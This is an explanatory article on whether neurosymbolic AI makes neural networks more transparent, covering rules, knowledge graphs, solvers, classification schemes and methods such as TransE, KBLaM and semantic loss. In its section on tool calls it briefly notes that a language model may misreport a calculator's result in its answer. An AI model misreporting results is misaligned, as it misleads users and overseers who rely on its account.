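# Neurosymbolic AI as a route to transparent models

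## Why would symbols make a neural network easier to understand?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbols that people can read, such as rules, stores of facts and programs. Researchers pursue this combination partly for accuracy, smaller training sets and safety, and partly for transparency. A neural network can classify a photograph or finish a sentence very well while its users have little idea how it reached the result, whereas people already use rules and statements of fact to record what they know.

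The neural and symbolic halves of the field began together. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. After the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers split into two camps with separate conferences and journals. The symbolic camp had its great success in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, and the neural camp had its own in the 2010s with deep learning. d'Avila Garcez (2025) tells the history this way in *Neurosymbolic AI*, regards the split as a mistake that slowed everyone down, and presents neurosymbolic AI as a third wave that repairs it.

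### Networks and embeddings

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers to produce a result. A training program sets the weights, typically by starting them at random and adjusting them over many examples in whatever direction brings the output closer to the right answer. For example, a small network might take a picture from a car's dashboard camera and return one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the picture contains a red light.

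A neural network represents a word, object or fact as a list of numbers called an embedding. In a toy language model with three numbers per word, "Santiago" might be (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and "Lima" (0.7, 0.2, −0.4). The lists are similar because the two words appear in similar sentences, but no single number stands for "capital city". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) call this a distributed representation, in which a concept is a vector of continuous values, and contrast it with a localist representation, in which each concept has its own identifier.

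Distributed representations help neural networks learn but make them hard for people to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a large language model spreads its computation over many layers and billions of parameters, and represents far more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts therefore overlap, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such a network as it stands and separate the overlapping concepts. Neurosymbolic researchers instead put some of the knowledge or reasoning into a form that is readable from the start.

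### Symbols, rules and solvers

A symbol, such as "pedestrian" or "stop", is a discrete token with a stated meaning and rules for combining it with other symbols. A rule joins symbols into a general statement. In an example from d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, if X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y, then X is the grandfather of Y. This rule holds for every family, including those nobody has collected data on.

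A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object. Researchers still dispute the definition, but *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, in which the fact that Santiago is the capital of Chile becomes the triple (Santiago, capital of, Chile). It is called a graph because each subject and object can be drawn as a point and each relation as an arrow between two points. An ontology formally states the classes and relations in a domain and the rules that hold between them. "All capitals are cities" belongs in an ontology because it concerns a whole class of places. A program can combine this rule with the fact about Santiago to derive that Santiago is a city, even though nobody entered that fact.

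A solver is a program that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules. Theorem provers, constraint solvers and planners are all solvers. Given "the museum closes on Monday or Tuesday" and "the museum does not close on Monday", a solver returns Tuesday. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, can handle problems with millions of variables, more than any person could work through. They also warn that exact reasoning can require too much computation on hard problems, especially when they involve probabilities.

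### The driving rule

A toy driving task shows how the pieces fit together. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take images from a dashboard camera and one traffic rule: the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In logic,

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

where ∨ means "or", including the case of both, and ⇔ means "if and only if". The second half of "if and only if" has consequences of its own. Under this rule the car must stop for a pedestrian, and it must also keep going when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light.

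The rule is about pedestrians, but an image is a grid of pixels, so no program can apply the rule to an image directly. Instead, a network uses the pixels to predict named intermediate variables, called concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a symbolic component reasons over them. For one image, the network in the example outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian".

The crudest method is to round each probability to true or false. Red light becomes true, pedestrian becomes false, and the rule gives "stop". A more careful method keeps the uncertainty and weights all four possible situations by their probabilities. This calculation is short if the two concepts are independent given the image.

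| Pedestrian | Red light | Action under the rule | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | stop | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| yes | no | stop | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| no | no | go | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |

The probabilities of the three situations that call for stopping add up to 0.92, so the car stops. Anyone can redo this calculation by hand, but they can't tell from it why the network gave "red light" a probability of 0.9.

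### Four meanings of "transparent"

Someone who calls a neurosymbolic system transparent might mean that a person can read its knowledge, trace one of its decisions, check that it meets a requirement, or change a fact in it and predict the effect. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

The simplest reason is that people can read symbols. The driving rule is one line long, and a traffic lawyer could spot a mistake in it, but no one could do that by reading a file of weights. However, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede that a large knowledge base, taken as a whole, may be no more explainable than a large network. They mention random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree amounts to a set of logical formulas, but the forest is still hard to explain.

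They answer that a person can still trace each individual case. However many rules a knowledge base contains, each conclusion comes with a proof history, which lists the facts and rules that led to it. For the car, the trace runs from "red light, 0.9" through the rule to "stop". The corresponding record inside a network is the flow of numbers through every layer, which is complete but which a person can do very little with.

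A safety engineer may want to check a requirement, for example that the car never drives on when there is a pedestrian. A solver can take the driving rule, add "pedestrian" and "not stop", and search for a situation in which all three hold. There is none, so the rule meets the requirement in every case, not just the tested ones. Marra and colleagues note that penalising a network during training for breaking a rule encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it on future inputs, whereas a separate decision layer can check each proposed action against a formal specification and reject the ones that fail. This layer can work even if nobody understands the network, but its guarantee depends on the specification being right and on assumptions about how well the system perceives its surroundings.

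Changing a fact is the most demanding of the four. Suppose the car becomes an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. An engineer can amend the rule and work out by hand that decisions will differ only in an emergency with a red light and no pedestrian. With a network alone, the engineer would normally have to train it on new examples and then test what else had changed. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes this kind of control part of the definition of interpretability. Under this definition, a model must expose checkpoints that are meaningful to people while it is still computing, and any change made to them must carry through to the output. In Yang's example, a customer-service system handles a refund request, and the company can inspect and correct the refund amount before the system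 acts on it.

### The case for combining the two

Proponents of neurosymbolic AI argue that neural networks and symbolic systems are suited to different tasks. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Sheth, Roy and Gaur, 2023) compares these tasks to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between a fast System 1, which turns raw sensation into symbols, and a deliberate System 2, which relates those symbols to background knowledge in order to reason and plan. Neural networks are very good at the first task, but they don't explicitly represent background knowledge, which makes it hard to evaluate how well they do the second. Symbolic systems do represent knowledge explicitly, but have little capacity to process large volumes of raw data. Proponents therefore suggest combining the two, either by compressing symbolic knowledge into the network (lowering) or by mapping what the network has learned to explicit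 symbols (lifting).

Sheth and colleagues hope this will produce an audit trail, a record of inputs, intermediate steps and outputs in the vocabulary of the people who use the system. They contrast it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output and are more useful to developers than to doctors or judges. They prefer knowledge graphs to formal logic for the symbolic half of the system because graphs are easier to update.

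d'Avila Garcez puts the weight on a cycle. Researchers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason about it formally, feed the result back into the network and train again. Suppose the extraction yields the rule A → B, where A and B stand for the activation of two groups of neurons. An expert can then ask what would follow if B were false, what is the smallest change to A that would bring the probability of B below one half, or whether B is true only if A is. The network may have learned nothing beyond correlations, and the description still opens it to what-if questions. The weak point, by d'Avila Garcez's own account, is the extraction. It is the main bottleneck at scale, and for networks the size of large language models it may be impossible.

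Yang argues that making the whole model readable would reduce its capacity too much. The number of concepts a network can pack into nearly perpendicular directions of a space grows exponentially with the space's dimension. If each direction had to hold one clean concept, that number would grow only linearly. Making only a limited set of checkpoints readable leaves the rest of the network unconstrained. But somebody has to supply the symbols for those checkpoints, and Yang cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, as evidence that experts cannot build by hand a symbol system that covers as much as a language model does.

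Claims that symbols make neural networks easier to understand go further than the current evidence. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) notes many claims that neurosymbolic systems are trustworthy, but no full empirical study of them. Sheth and colleagues do report one comparison, from a system that assists with mental-health diagnosis, in which expert satisfaction reached 70% with a closely integrated design and 47% with language models that only call on outside tools. However, experts can be satisfied with a response without being able to follow how the system produced it.

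Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, from November 2026, describes a system for factories, funded by the US Department of Energy. Students are training networks to spot cracks, porosity and other defects in images of welds, and are building a knowledge graph from welding rules and standards. If the network detects porosity, the system is meant to follow the links from that defect to a likely cause, such as an electrode moving too fast, and suggest an adjustment for the welder to check. Engineers will be able to add rules as they learn them. A second case study is about balancing an assembly line at General Motors. The team is still building the system and has reported no findings from either case study.

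### The premise

The argument for neurosymbolic transparency depends on the symbols staying connected to what the network computes. In the welding example, the explanation would begin at the word "porosity". If the network applies that word to something else, such as a shadow on the metal, the graph will still return a reasonable-looking cause and remedy. According to Marra and colleagues, neurosymbolic models are typically interpretable by design when the symbols have the same meanings in the neural and symbolic parts and the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity. Even then, they add, an explanation is faithful only to the symbolic step and does not account for how the network produced its symbols.

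Symbols don't always show how a network works. A rule used only as a penalty during training may play no part when the finished network runs, and a rule extracted from a network may describe it badly. A system can also find a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives the right answers and obeys the rules even though its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues hold that interpretability and the ability to reuse concepts in a new task both depend on the concepts having the right meanings.

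In the driving example, suppose the "red light" output also rises for pedestrians, while the "pedestrian" output stays low. The car still stops whenever it should, and the rule is as easy to read as before, but the trace reports a red light on a street with no traffic lights. If an engineer then changes the rule to let ambulances pass red lights in an emergency, a solver will confirm that the new rule stops the ambulance for every pedestrian, but the ambulance will drive towards people whom the network has labelled "red light".

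## How are neurosymbolic systems classified?

Some neurosymbolic systems keep their symbols in a program that runs beside the network, while others turn them into weights or embeddings before deployment. This affects transparency because an engineer can only catch a mislabelled "red light" if the system has an output with that name, and many systems don't. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify systems by such differences, but Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) note in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* that none is universally accepted.

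### Lowering and lifting

Sheth and colleagues classify systems by where the reasoning happens: inside the network in lowering, and in a symbolic component in lifting.

Lowering can start from a knowledge graph (category 1a) or from formal logic (1b). With a knowledge graph, developers either turn it into embeddings that the network combines with its own, or use it as a mask that changes which parts of an input the network relates to each other. With formal logic, they compress objects and statements about them by factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a product of smaller ones.

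Lifting systems differ in how closely their components work together. In a decoupled system (2a), a language model splits a request into tasks, passes each task to a ready-made tool such as a search engine or a mathematics program, and turns the results into an answer. In an intertwined system (2b), developers train the components together, so training can use an error in the final output to adjust every step that led to it. In Sheth and colleagues' example of a mental-health assistant, one component links passages of a patient's text to the variables of a diagnostic model, and those variables constrain a text generator's reply.

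They rate each category as low, medium or high on six abilities.

| Ability | Graph lowering (1a) | Logic lowering (1b) | Decoupled lifting (2a) | Intertwined lifting (2b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing raw data at scale | High: networks can compress graphs with billions of links | Low: compressing logic takes too much computation | High: the language model does this well | High: the networks keep this ability |
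| Abstraction, analogy and planning | Medium: compression loses detail about relations | Medium: similar to graph lowering | Medium: depends on how well the model understands the request | High: developers can train every component for the task |
| Explaining results to users | Low: the graph's meaning is no longer explicit | Low: users would have to learn formal logic | Medium: users can read the model's steps, but the model may misread the request | High: flexible design and close coupling |
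| Obeying constraints from the domain | Medium: a constraint may not survive all the layers | Low: users would have to write it in logic | Medium: depends on how well the model understands a written instruction | High: flexible design and close coupling |
| Extending to new uses | High: developers can plug in another graph | Low: the same barrier of formal logic | High: many models and tools are available | High: flexible design and close coupling |
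| Adapting over time | High: developers can keep editing the graph | Low: the same barrier of formal logic | Low: language models are expensive to retrain | High: flexible design and close coupling |

Graph lowering scores low on explanation because it compresses the graph. If a developer lowers the triple (Santiago, capital of, Chile) into a network, the triple becomes lists of numbers, which the network blends with many others over its layers. A user can't then find the fact and see whether an answer depended on it, and has only saliency maps and similar techniques to explain the answer.

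In the mental-health example, intertwined lifting scores high because the named variables are kept until the decision. A clinician can see which variables the assistant found in the patient's text and how they limited its reply. Decoupled lifting scores in between: users can read the chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes in ordinary language before it answers), but the model may relate the request to the wrong concepts.

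### Testing the ratings

Three researchers assigned the ratings by judgment, without setting thresholds for "medium" or "high". They also rated two methods low on explanation for different reasons: graph lowering because the graph's meaning is no longer visible, and logic lowering because most users can't read logic. The second reason wouldn't apply to a safety engineer who checks driving rules with a solver. All three medium ratings for decoupled lifting depend on how well language models interpreted requests in 2023, and they do this much better now.

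The case for intertwined lifting is the weakest. Sheth and colleagues write that a change to any component leads to positive changes in all the others, but joint training can spread an error just as easily and can also lead to reasoning shortcuts.

The ratings rest on only one measurement, a comparison of expert satisfaction (70% against 47%). Sheth and colleagues name OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as an example of the language models that scored 47%, and cite Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2022), *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, as their source. But that paper dates from April 2022, and OpenAI didn't release text-davinci-003 until that November. The abstract of a later paper on the method, *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, gives the same two percentages, but as measures of agreement with users, and attributes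 the 47% to "other XAI methods" (other techniques for explaining AI). So it is unclear whether the 47% was ever a result for a language model that calls tools.

Roy and colleagues built their system around the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a series of questions that clinicians use to assess risk. They started from posts by 448 users of suicide-related forums on Reddit, which experts had already labelled by severity, and added a record of the questions and answers behind each label. For a new post, the system compares passages of one or two sentences with each question. It treats question *i* as answered "yes" if

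K(passage, question *i*) ≥ θ*ᵢ*

where K measures the similarity of the two embeddings and θ*ᵢ* is a threshold that the system learns for that question. The answers form a path through a decision tree, and the path ends in a label. Each path also carries a weight from the human annotators. If two out of three annotators took the same path for a post, that post contributes two-thirds, and the system averages over all the training posts.

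A clinician can inspect the questions, the answers and the passages behind them, which is far more than a saliency map provides. But the embeddings remain opaque, and a passage's similarity to a question is an imperfect substitute for an answer. For example, a sentence in which someone denies having a thought may have an embedding close to that of the question about that thought.

Even if the 47% did come from text-davinci-003, researchers couldn't use it to determine what the decision tree contributed, because one system would be tailored to a single clinical scale and trained on posts that experts had labelled with it, while the other would be a general-purpose language model. To isolate the tree's effect, they would have to keep the network and data the same and remove only the tree.

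Roy and colleagues ran a similar test for accuracy, using the same embedding models with and without the tree. Accuracy was up to almost 15 percentage points higher with the tree, though they caution that they still have to rule out other causes, such as the effect of collecting more data. The best results, with and without the tree, came from word2vec, a 2013 embedding method that they trained from scratch on suicide-related posts. It beat all the larger pretrained language models they tried, so the choice of training text mattered as well as the symbols. These results don't measure how much the tree improved the explanations.

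### Kautz's six types

The computer scientist Henry Kautz classifies neurosymbolic systems by architecture. He presented the scheme in a 2020 lecture and published it in 2022 in *The Third AI Summer*. Its notation puts the controlling component outside the brackets, so Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a neural network, and Neuro[Symbolic] is a neural network with symbolic reasoning inside it.

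Some accounts of the lecture list only five types, so a type number alone can mislead. The table uses the six-type version and shows the closer of the two families beside each type. The match is approximate because Kautz was asking different questions from Sheth's group.

| Type | How it works | Example | Nearest family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A network turns symbols into other symbols | Machine translation, with words going in and words coming out | Neither: the network has no symbolic part |
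| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, in which a search program uses networks to judge positions in the game of Go | Decoupled lifting, with the symbolic program in charge |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program exchange inputs and outputs | A system in which a network lists the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them | Lifting, decoupled or intertwined |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge goes into a network through its training | A network that learns to solve integrals from examples made with symbolic algebra | Lowering |
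| 5 | Logical rules become a soft constraint on a network's embeddings | Logic Tensor Networks, which add logical statements to the training objective | Lowering from formal logic |
| 6 | A network carries out symbolic reasoning internally | No agreed example | Neither fits well |

Later authors disagree about the borders between types. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb extend type 4 to networks whose structure and starting weights encode rules, whereas Scaraggi and colleagues put rules in the weights under type 5. Scaraggi and colleagues also report that Kautz knew of no system that had reached type 6. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue that early neurosymbolic work did achieve full integration, though not yet for combinatorial reasoning (searching through many possible combinations). Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, go further and give systems with differentiable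 logic as standard examples of type 6.

A language model that calls a solver is also hard to classify. The two components exchange inputs and outputs, which suggests type 3. But the language model controls when the solver runs, which looks more like type 6, written as Neuro[Symbolic] in Kautz's notation.

Scaraggi and colleagues describe the six types as running from the least to the most mature integration, but a higher number doesn't mean a more transparent system. AlphaGo is type 2, and its search program keeps an explicit tree of the moves it considered, even if nobody can say why a network rated one position above another. A type 6 system would reason within its network's weights and might leave nothing for a person to read.

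### One place per concept, or many

The distinction between localist and distributed representations cuts across both schemes. In a localist network, the driving rule could take up three units, named "pedestrian", "red light" and "stop". Suppose each unit is either 0 or 1, and "stop" switches on when

1 × pedestrian + 1 × red light ≥ 0.5

The unit then switches on whenever there is a pedestrian, a red light or both, and stays off otherwise. Anyone who knows the units' names can recover the rule from two weights and a threshold. In a distributed network, no particular weight would correspond to the rule.

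d'Avila Garcez and Lamb apply this distinction to Kautz's types. They describe type 4 systems as tightly integrated but localist, and type 5 systems as tightly integrated but distributed. In Logical Neural Networks, for example, each neuron matches one element of a logical formula, whereas Logic Tensor Networks spread their concepts over embeddings. Sheth and colleagues would count both as lowering from formal logic and rate both low on explanation, although an expert could read the formula in one of them directly from the network.

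d'Avila Garcez and Lamb see two ways to combine neural learning with symbolic reasoning. Developers can translate the symbols into the network and let it reason internally, in which case they may still want to extract a symbolic description afterwards so that people can understand it. Or they can connect the network to a separate symbolic system, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb think may be the best choice in practice, since learning is continuous and approximate while reasoning is discrete and exact.

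### Two kinds of lifting

The word "lifting" covers both extracting rules from a trained network and having a language model pass part of a problem to a tool. These activities expose very different things, but both end with explicit symbols and fit the definition that Sheth and colleagues give. Their two subcategories of lifting, however, describe only pipelines of working components, so rule extraction has no obvious place in either.

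An extracted rule is meant to summarise how a network treats every input. For example, researchers might extract the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" from a driving network. The rule's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. If fidelity is 95%, the rule is wrong about the network's output for 5% of images, and a user can't tell from the rule which images those are.

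The record of a tool call describes one exchange between the network and another system. If a language model sends "17 × 24" to a calculator and gets back 408, the record shows exactly what was sent and returned. But it doesn't explain why the model chose to multiply those numbers, and collecting more records wouldn't explain how the model decides. The model may still misreport the result in its answer.

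Putting the two in one category makes tool use seem to reveal more about a system's reasoning than it does. A company could truthfully say that its assistant "lifts" its reasoning into symbols even if people can inspect only a list of searches and calculations.

### What counts as neurosymbolic?

Researchers also disagree about whether tool use belongs in the field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for neurosymbolic AI for decades, defines the field broadly in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He includes Code Interpreter, which lets a language model write and run programs, because running code uses symbolic AI for an important part of the work. He also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line file that is largely one long if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting.

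Marcus credits Claude Code's success to its symbolic parts rather than scale, but he reports no test with those parts removed. The label "symbolic" also doesn't guarantee readable code, since Marcus calls this same code a mess. Even if the code were tidy, reading it would show only how the program handles the language model's output, not why the model wrote a particular line of code.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also count code interpreters and describe the field as a "broad church". They concede in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a SAT solver. Kautz's recent work tends toward a similar view. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, a web page that lists Kautz's papers, describes the subject as giving large language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

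Mättas and colleagues, who survey work from 2020 to mid-2026, use a stricter definition. They require a neurosymbolic system to have an explicit symbolic representation with defined meanings and operations, such as a set of rules, a program or a knowledge graph that a program can query. Those operations must also take a direct part in training or inference, for example by constraining or checking what the network does. They treat plain document retrieval and tool calls as related work rather than neurosymbolic systems, and they exclude a chain of thought unless it has a formal structure that a program can run or check.

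Belle and Marcus give the example of a question about the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. If a language model finds a web page and repeats the number on it, Mättas and colleagues would call that retrieval. If the model writes a formal query and a database engine executes it, the system qualifies as neurosymbolic. A language model that writes and runs a Python program should qualify by the same test, because the program is an explicit structure with defined meaning. The two camps therefore disagree less about code interpreters than they appear to. They differ mainly over retrieval, simple tool calls and the ordinary software that surrounds a model.

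Mättas and colleagues make this distinction because using a tool can reduce errors without certifying that an answer is correct. Formal checking also has limits, since a database engine will execute a well-formed query even if the query is for the wrong data.

One classification uses nine interface patterns, which describe how a system's neural and symbolic parts connect. A system can have several of these patterns, rather than being assigned a single type.

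| Pattern | What happens | What a person could read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I0 | A model retrieves documents or calls a tool | The documents and calls |
| I1 | A network produces a query, program or plan for a symbolic component | The query, program or plan |
| I2 | Rules, constraints or an ontology shape a network's training | The original rules, but not what the network made of them |
| I3 | A symbolic component runs, checks or repairs a network's proposal | The proposal and the result |
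| I4 | A rule or filter restricts the system's outputs while it runs | The rule or filter |
| I5 | A formal checker verifies a property under stated assumptions | The specification and the certificate |
| I6 | A solver or planner hands a subtask to a network | The steps of the search or proof |
| I7 | The neural and symbolic parts repeatedly exchange proposals and corrections | Each proposal and correction |
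| I8 | People audit and revise the system through a set procedure | The log and the record of changes |

The patterns divide lifting more finely than Sheth and colleagues do. Plain tool calls fall under I0, and AlphaGo under I6. Mättas and colleagues still group Craven and Shavlik's 1995 method for extracting rules from a trained network with systems in which a network writes a query, placing both under I1. They distinguish the two with a second label for the connection's purpose, which is oversight for rule extraction and usually reasoning or knowledge for a query.

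They also tag the evidence for each claim. "Measured" means a paper reports an experiment with a stated task, dataset and measure, and "formal" means it proves or checks a property under explicit assumptions. "Claimed" means its authors assert something without either kind of support, and "not evaluated" means they didn't examine the matter. By this standard, nearly all the ratings by Sheth and colleagues would be "claimed".

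Mättas and colleagues applied the scheme to 152 papers, many of which appear more than once. The tags in their tables add up very differently for performance and for understandability:

| Goal | Measured | Formal | Claimed | Not evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 127 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Understandability | 41 | 6 | 29 | 7 |

About 91% of the performance tags are "measured", compared with 49% of the understandability tags. Researchers usually test whether a symbolic component makes a system work better, but more than a third of the understandability tags mark claims that nobody backed with an experiment or a proof. Mättas and colleagues add that an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the computation that produced the output, and that a well-formed rule or trace can still support a wrong conclusion.

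## How is symbolic knowledge put into a network, and can it be read afterwards?

Developers can put symbolic knowledge into a network, or "lower" it, in four main ways. They can turn a knowledge graph into embeddings, add a penalty for breaking a rule to the training objective, use rules to set the network's starting weights, or compile a whole program into weights. Sheth and colleagues rate lowering methods as a group low on explanation, but each method loses different information, and a compiled program loses almost none until someone compresses the network.

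### Knowledge graphs as embeddings

TransE, a method from 2013, represents each entity and each relation in a knowledge graph by one vector. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treat a relation as a movement through space, so that for every true triple

head + relation ≈ tail

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with Paris at (1, 2) and "capital of" equal to (2, −1). France should then be at their sum, (3, 1). To find out what Paris is the capital of, a program adds the two vectors and looks for the entity nearest their sum.

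Training starts from random vectors. For each true triple, the training program makes a false one by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity, and then computes

max(0, γ + distance for the true triple − distance for the false triple)

where γ is a margin, say 1. If Italy currently sits at (3.2, 1.3), the true triple (Paris, capital of, France) has a distance of 0 and the false triple (Paris, capital of, Italy) has a distance of about 0.36. The loss is 1 + 0 − 0.36 = 0.64, and training keeps moving the vectors until the false triple is at least 1 further off than the true one. The real method also fixes the length of every entity's vector at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer.

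Bordes and colleagues tested TransE, with 50 numbers per vector, on a part of Freebase (a large public store of facts) containing 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. They removed the head or tail from triples not used in training and ranked every entity as a replacement. The right entity ranked in the top ten 47.1% of the time, against 44.1% for the best earlier method. This makes TransE useful for suggesting missing facts, but it is a poor way to store known ones, which a database must return reliably. On a sample of 50,000 triples that were used in training, the right entity ranked in the top ten only 42.7% of the time, though that figure is probably too low because the test seems to count other true answers as mistakes.

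Some of the loss follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the graph contains both (France, borders, Spain) and (Spain, borders, France). If TransE represents both exactly, then

France + borders = Spain
Spain + borders = France

Putting the first equation into the second gives France + 2 × borders = France, so "borders" must be the zero vector, and France and Spain must have the same embedding. Paris is then as much the capital of Spain as of France. In practice, training reaches a compromise, with a short vector for "borders" and the two countries close together. A similar problem arises if France has several cities, because "France + has city" is a single point, and Paris and Lyon would both have to be there. Bordes and colleagues knew that a zero vector makes a relation an equivalence, and considered this an advantage for relations such as "sibling of".

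The vectors keep very little of the graph's transparency. A person can still read the original graph, but can't read it off the vectors. They can trace a prediction through one addition and a list of distances, but this doesn't explain why Paris is at (1, 2). The vectors also contain no explicit general rule that a solver could check. Facts are hard to change too, because moving Paris to correct one triple also changes its position in every other triple about Paris. However, *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) finds that embedding methods typically handle large graphs well, whereas rule-based methods often scale poorly but let a person trace each prediction back to the rules behind it.

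### Triples inside a language model

Other methods feed triples into a language model through its attention layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attention layer lets each token take in information from others. Each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer scores one token's query against the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. A mask sets some weights to zero so that certain tokens can't affect each other directly.

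*K-BERT* (2019) describes a model that uses such a mask to add triples to a sentence. Given the sentence "Paris hosts the summit" and the triple (Paris, capital of, France), the model inserts "capital of France" beside "Paris". The mask, called a visible matrix, hides the inserted words from everything except "Paris". *KVL-BERT* (2020), which applies the same idea to questions about images, explains that without the mask, an inserted fact would also change how the model represents unrelated words. The inserted words take position numbers that continue from "Paris", so the rest of the sentence keeps its original numbering.

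Without the mask, K-BERT did worse on a set of legal questions than plain BERT, the same language model with no knowledge graph. Adding true facts in the wrong way can therefore make a model less accurate.

A user can read and edit the triples given to K-BERT, because they appear in its input as plain words. But the mask only stops words such as "summit" and "France" from attending to each other directly. After one layer, the embedding of "Paris" contains some information from "France", and in the next layer "summit" can draw on that information through "Paris". So the user can't trace what the model did with the triples.

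Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, do without the inserted words. Their system takes triples in the form (name, property, value), such as (Chile, capital, Santiago), and works in three steps:

1. A ready-made text encoder turns "The capital of Chile" into one vector and "Santiago" into another.
2. A learned linear map converts these into a key and a value for every attention layer of the language model. Wang and colleagues call the result a knowledge token.
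3. Each token of the user's question can attend to all the knowledge tokens, as well as to the earlier tokens of the question. The knowledge tokens don't attend to each other.

Suppose a model has three triples, which give the capital of Chile, the capital of Peru and the currency of Chile, and a user asks for Chile's capital. If the query scores 5 against the first key and 2 against each of the others, the weights are in the ratio e⁵ : e² : e², or about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, leaving out the words of the question itself. The layer's output is then mostly "Santiago", with a little "Lima" and "peso" mixed in.

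Because the knowledge tokens do not attend to each other, memory use grows in proportion to the number of triples. It would grow with the square of that number if a developer pasted the same triples into the prompt as text. Wang and colleagues fitted more than 10,000 triples into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a single graphics processor, but ran out of memory at about 200 with ordinary text. They kept the language model's own weights fixed and trained the linear maps and an extra set of query weights on made-up triples.

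On other made-up triples, KBLaM answered about as well as the same model with the facts in its prompt. It did worse on triples from the emails of the energy company Enron, but still better than the model with no added facts. It learned to refuse questions that its triples couldn't answer, but as the number of triples grew, it began to refuse answerable questions too. This happened faster when the facts were in the prompt.

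Wang and colleagues call the attention weights interpretable. To test this, they averaged the weights over all attention heads in the 15th of the model's 32 layers and checked whether the right triple had the highest weight. It usually did, though less often on the Enron data. This is better than anything TransE offers, since a user can see a short list of triples that probably supported an answer. But the test covered only one layer, and it checked whether attention pointed to the right triple, not whether the answer depended on it. Wang and colleagues also found signs that knowledge tokens in the early layers help the model follow instructions rather than supply facts.

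Changing a fact works better here than in any other embedding method in this section, because an engineer can replace one knowledge token and leave the rest unchanged. However, each value has to fit into a vector of fixed length, and Wang and colleagues warn that exact names and numbers can get lost. For example, a company could update its refund limit in seconds, but the assistant might still quote a slightly wrong amount.

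Later systems keep this design. *SR-KI* (2025) also uses the subject and relation as the key and the object as the value, but it supervises the attention during training. Wang and colleagues had avoided this because they saw no clear way to choose which layers and heads to supervise. *AtlasKV* (2025) reduces the computing resources needed, so that they grow with the cube root of the number of triples. The cube root of a billion is 1,000, so a graph with a billion triples becomes practical.

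### Rules as a training penalty

With a penalty, the rule never enters the network as data. The training program measures how badly the network's outputs break the rule and adds the result to the quantity that training reduces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the penalty, up to a constant factor, as

semantic loss = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ)

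The network gives a probability pᵢ for each variable. The sum Σ runs over every situation that satisfies the rule. For each one, the formula multiplies pᵢ for the variables that are true by 1 − pᵢ for the variables that are false. So the sum is the probability of obeying the rule if each variable came up true or false independently, and the loss is large when that probability is small. The total loss is then

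ordinary loss + w × semantic loss

where the developer chooses the weight w.

In the driving example, the network gave "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, so the situations that call for stopping had a total probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the correct action is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083. If the correct action is "go", only the situation with neither a red light nor a pedestrian fits. Its probability is 0.08, so the loss is −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53, about thirty times as high.

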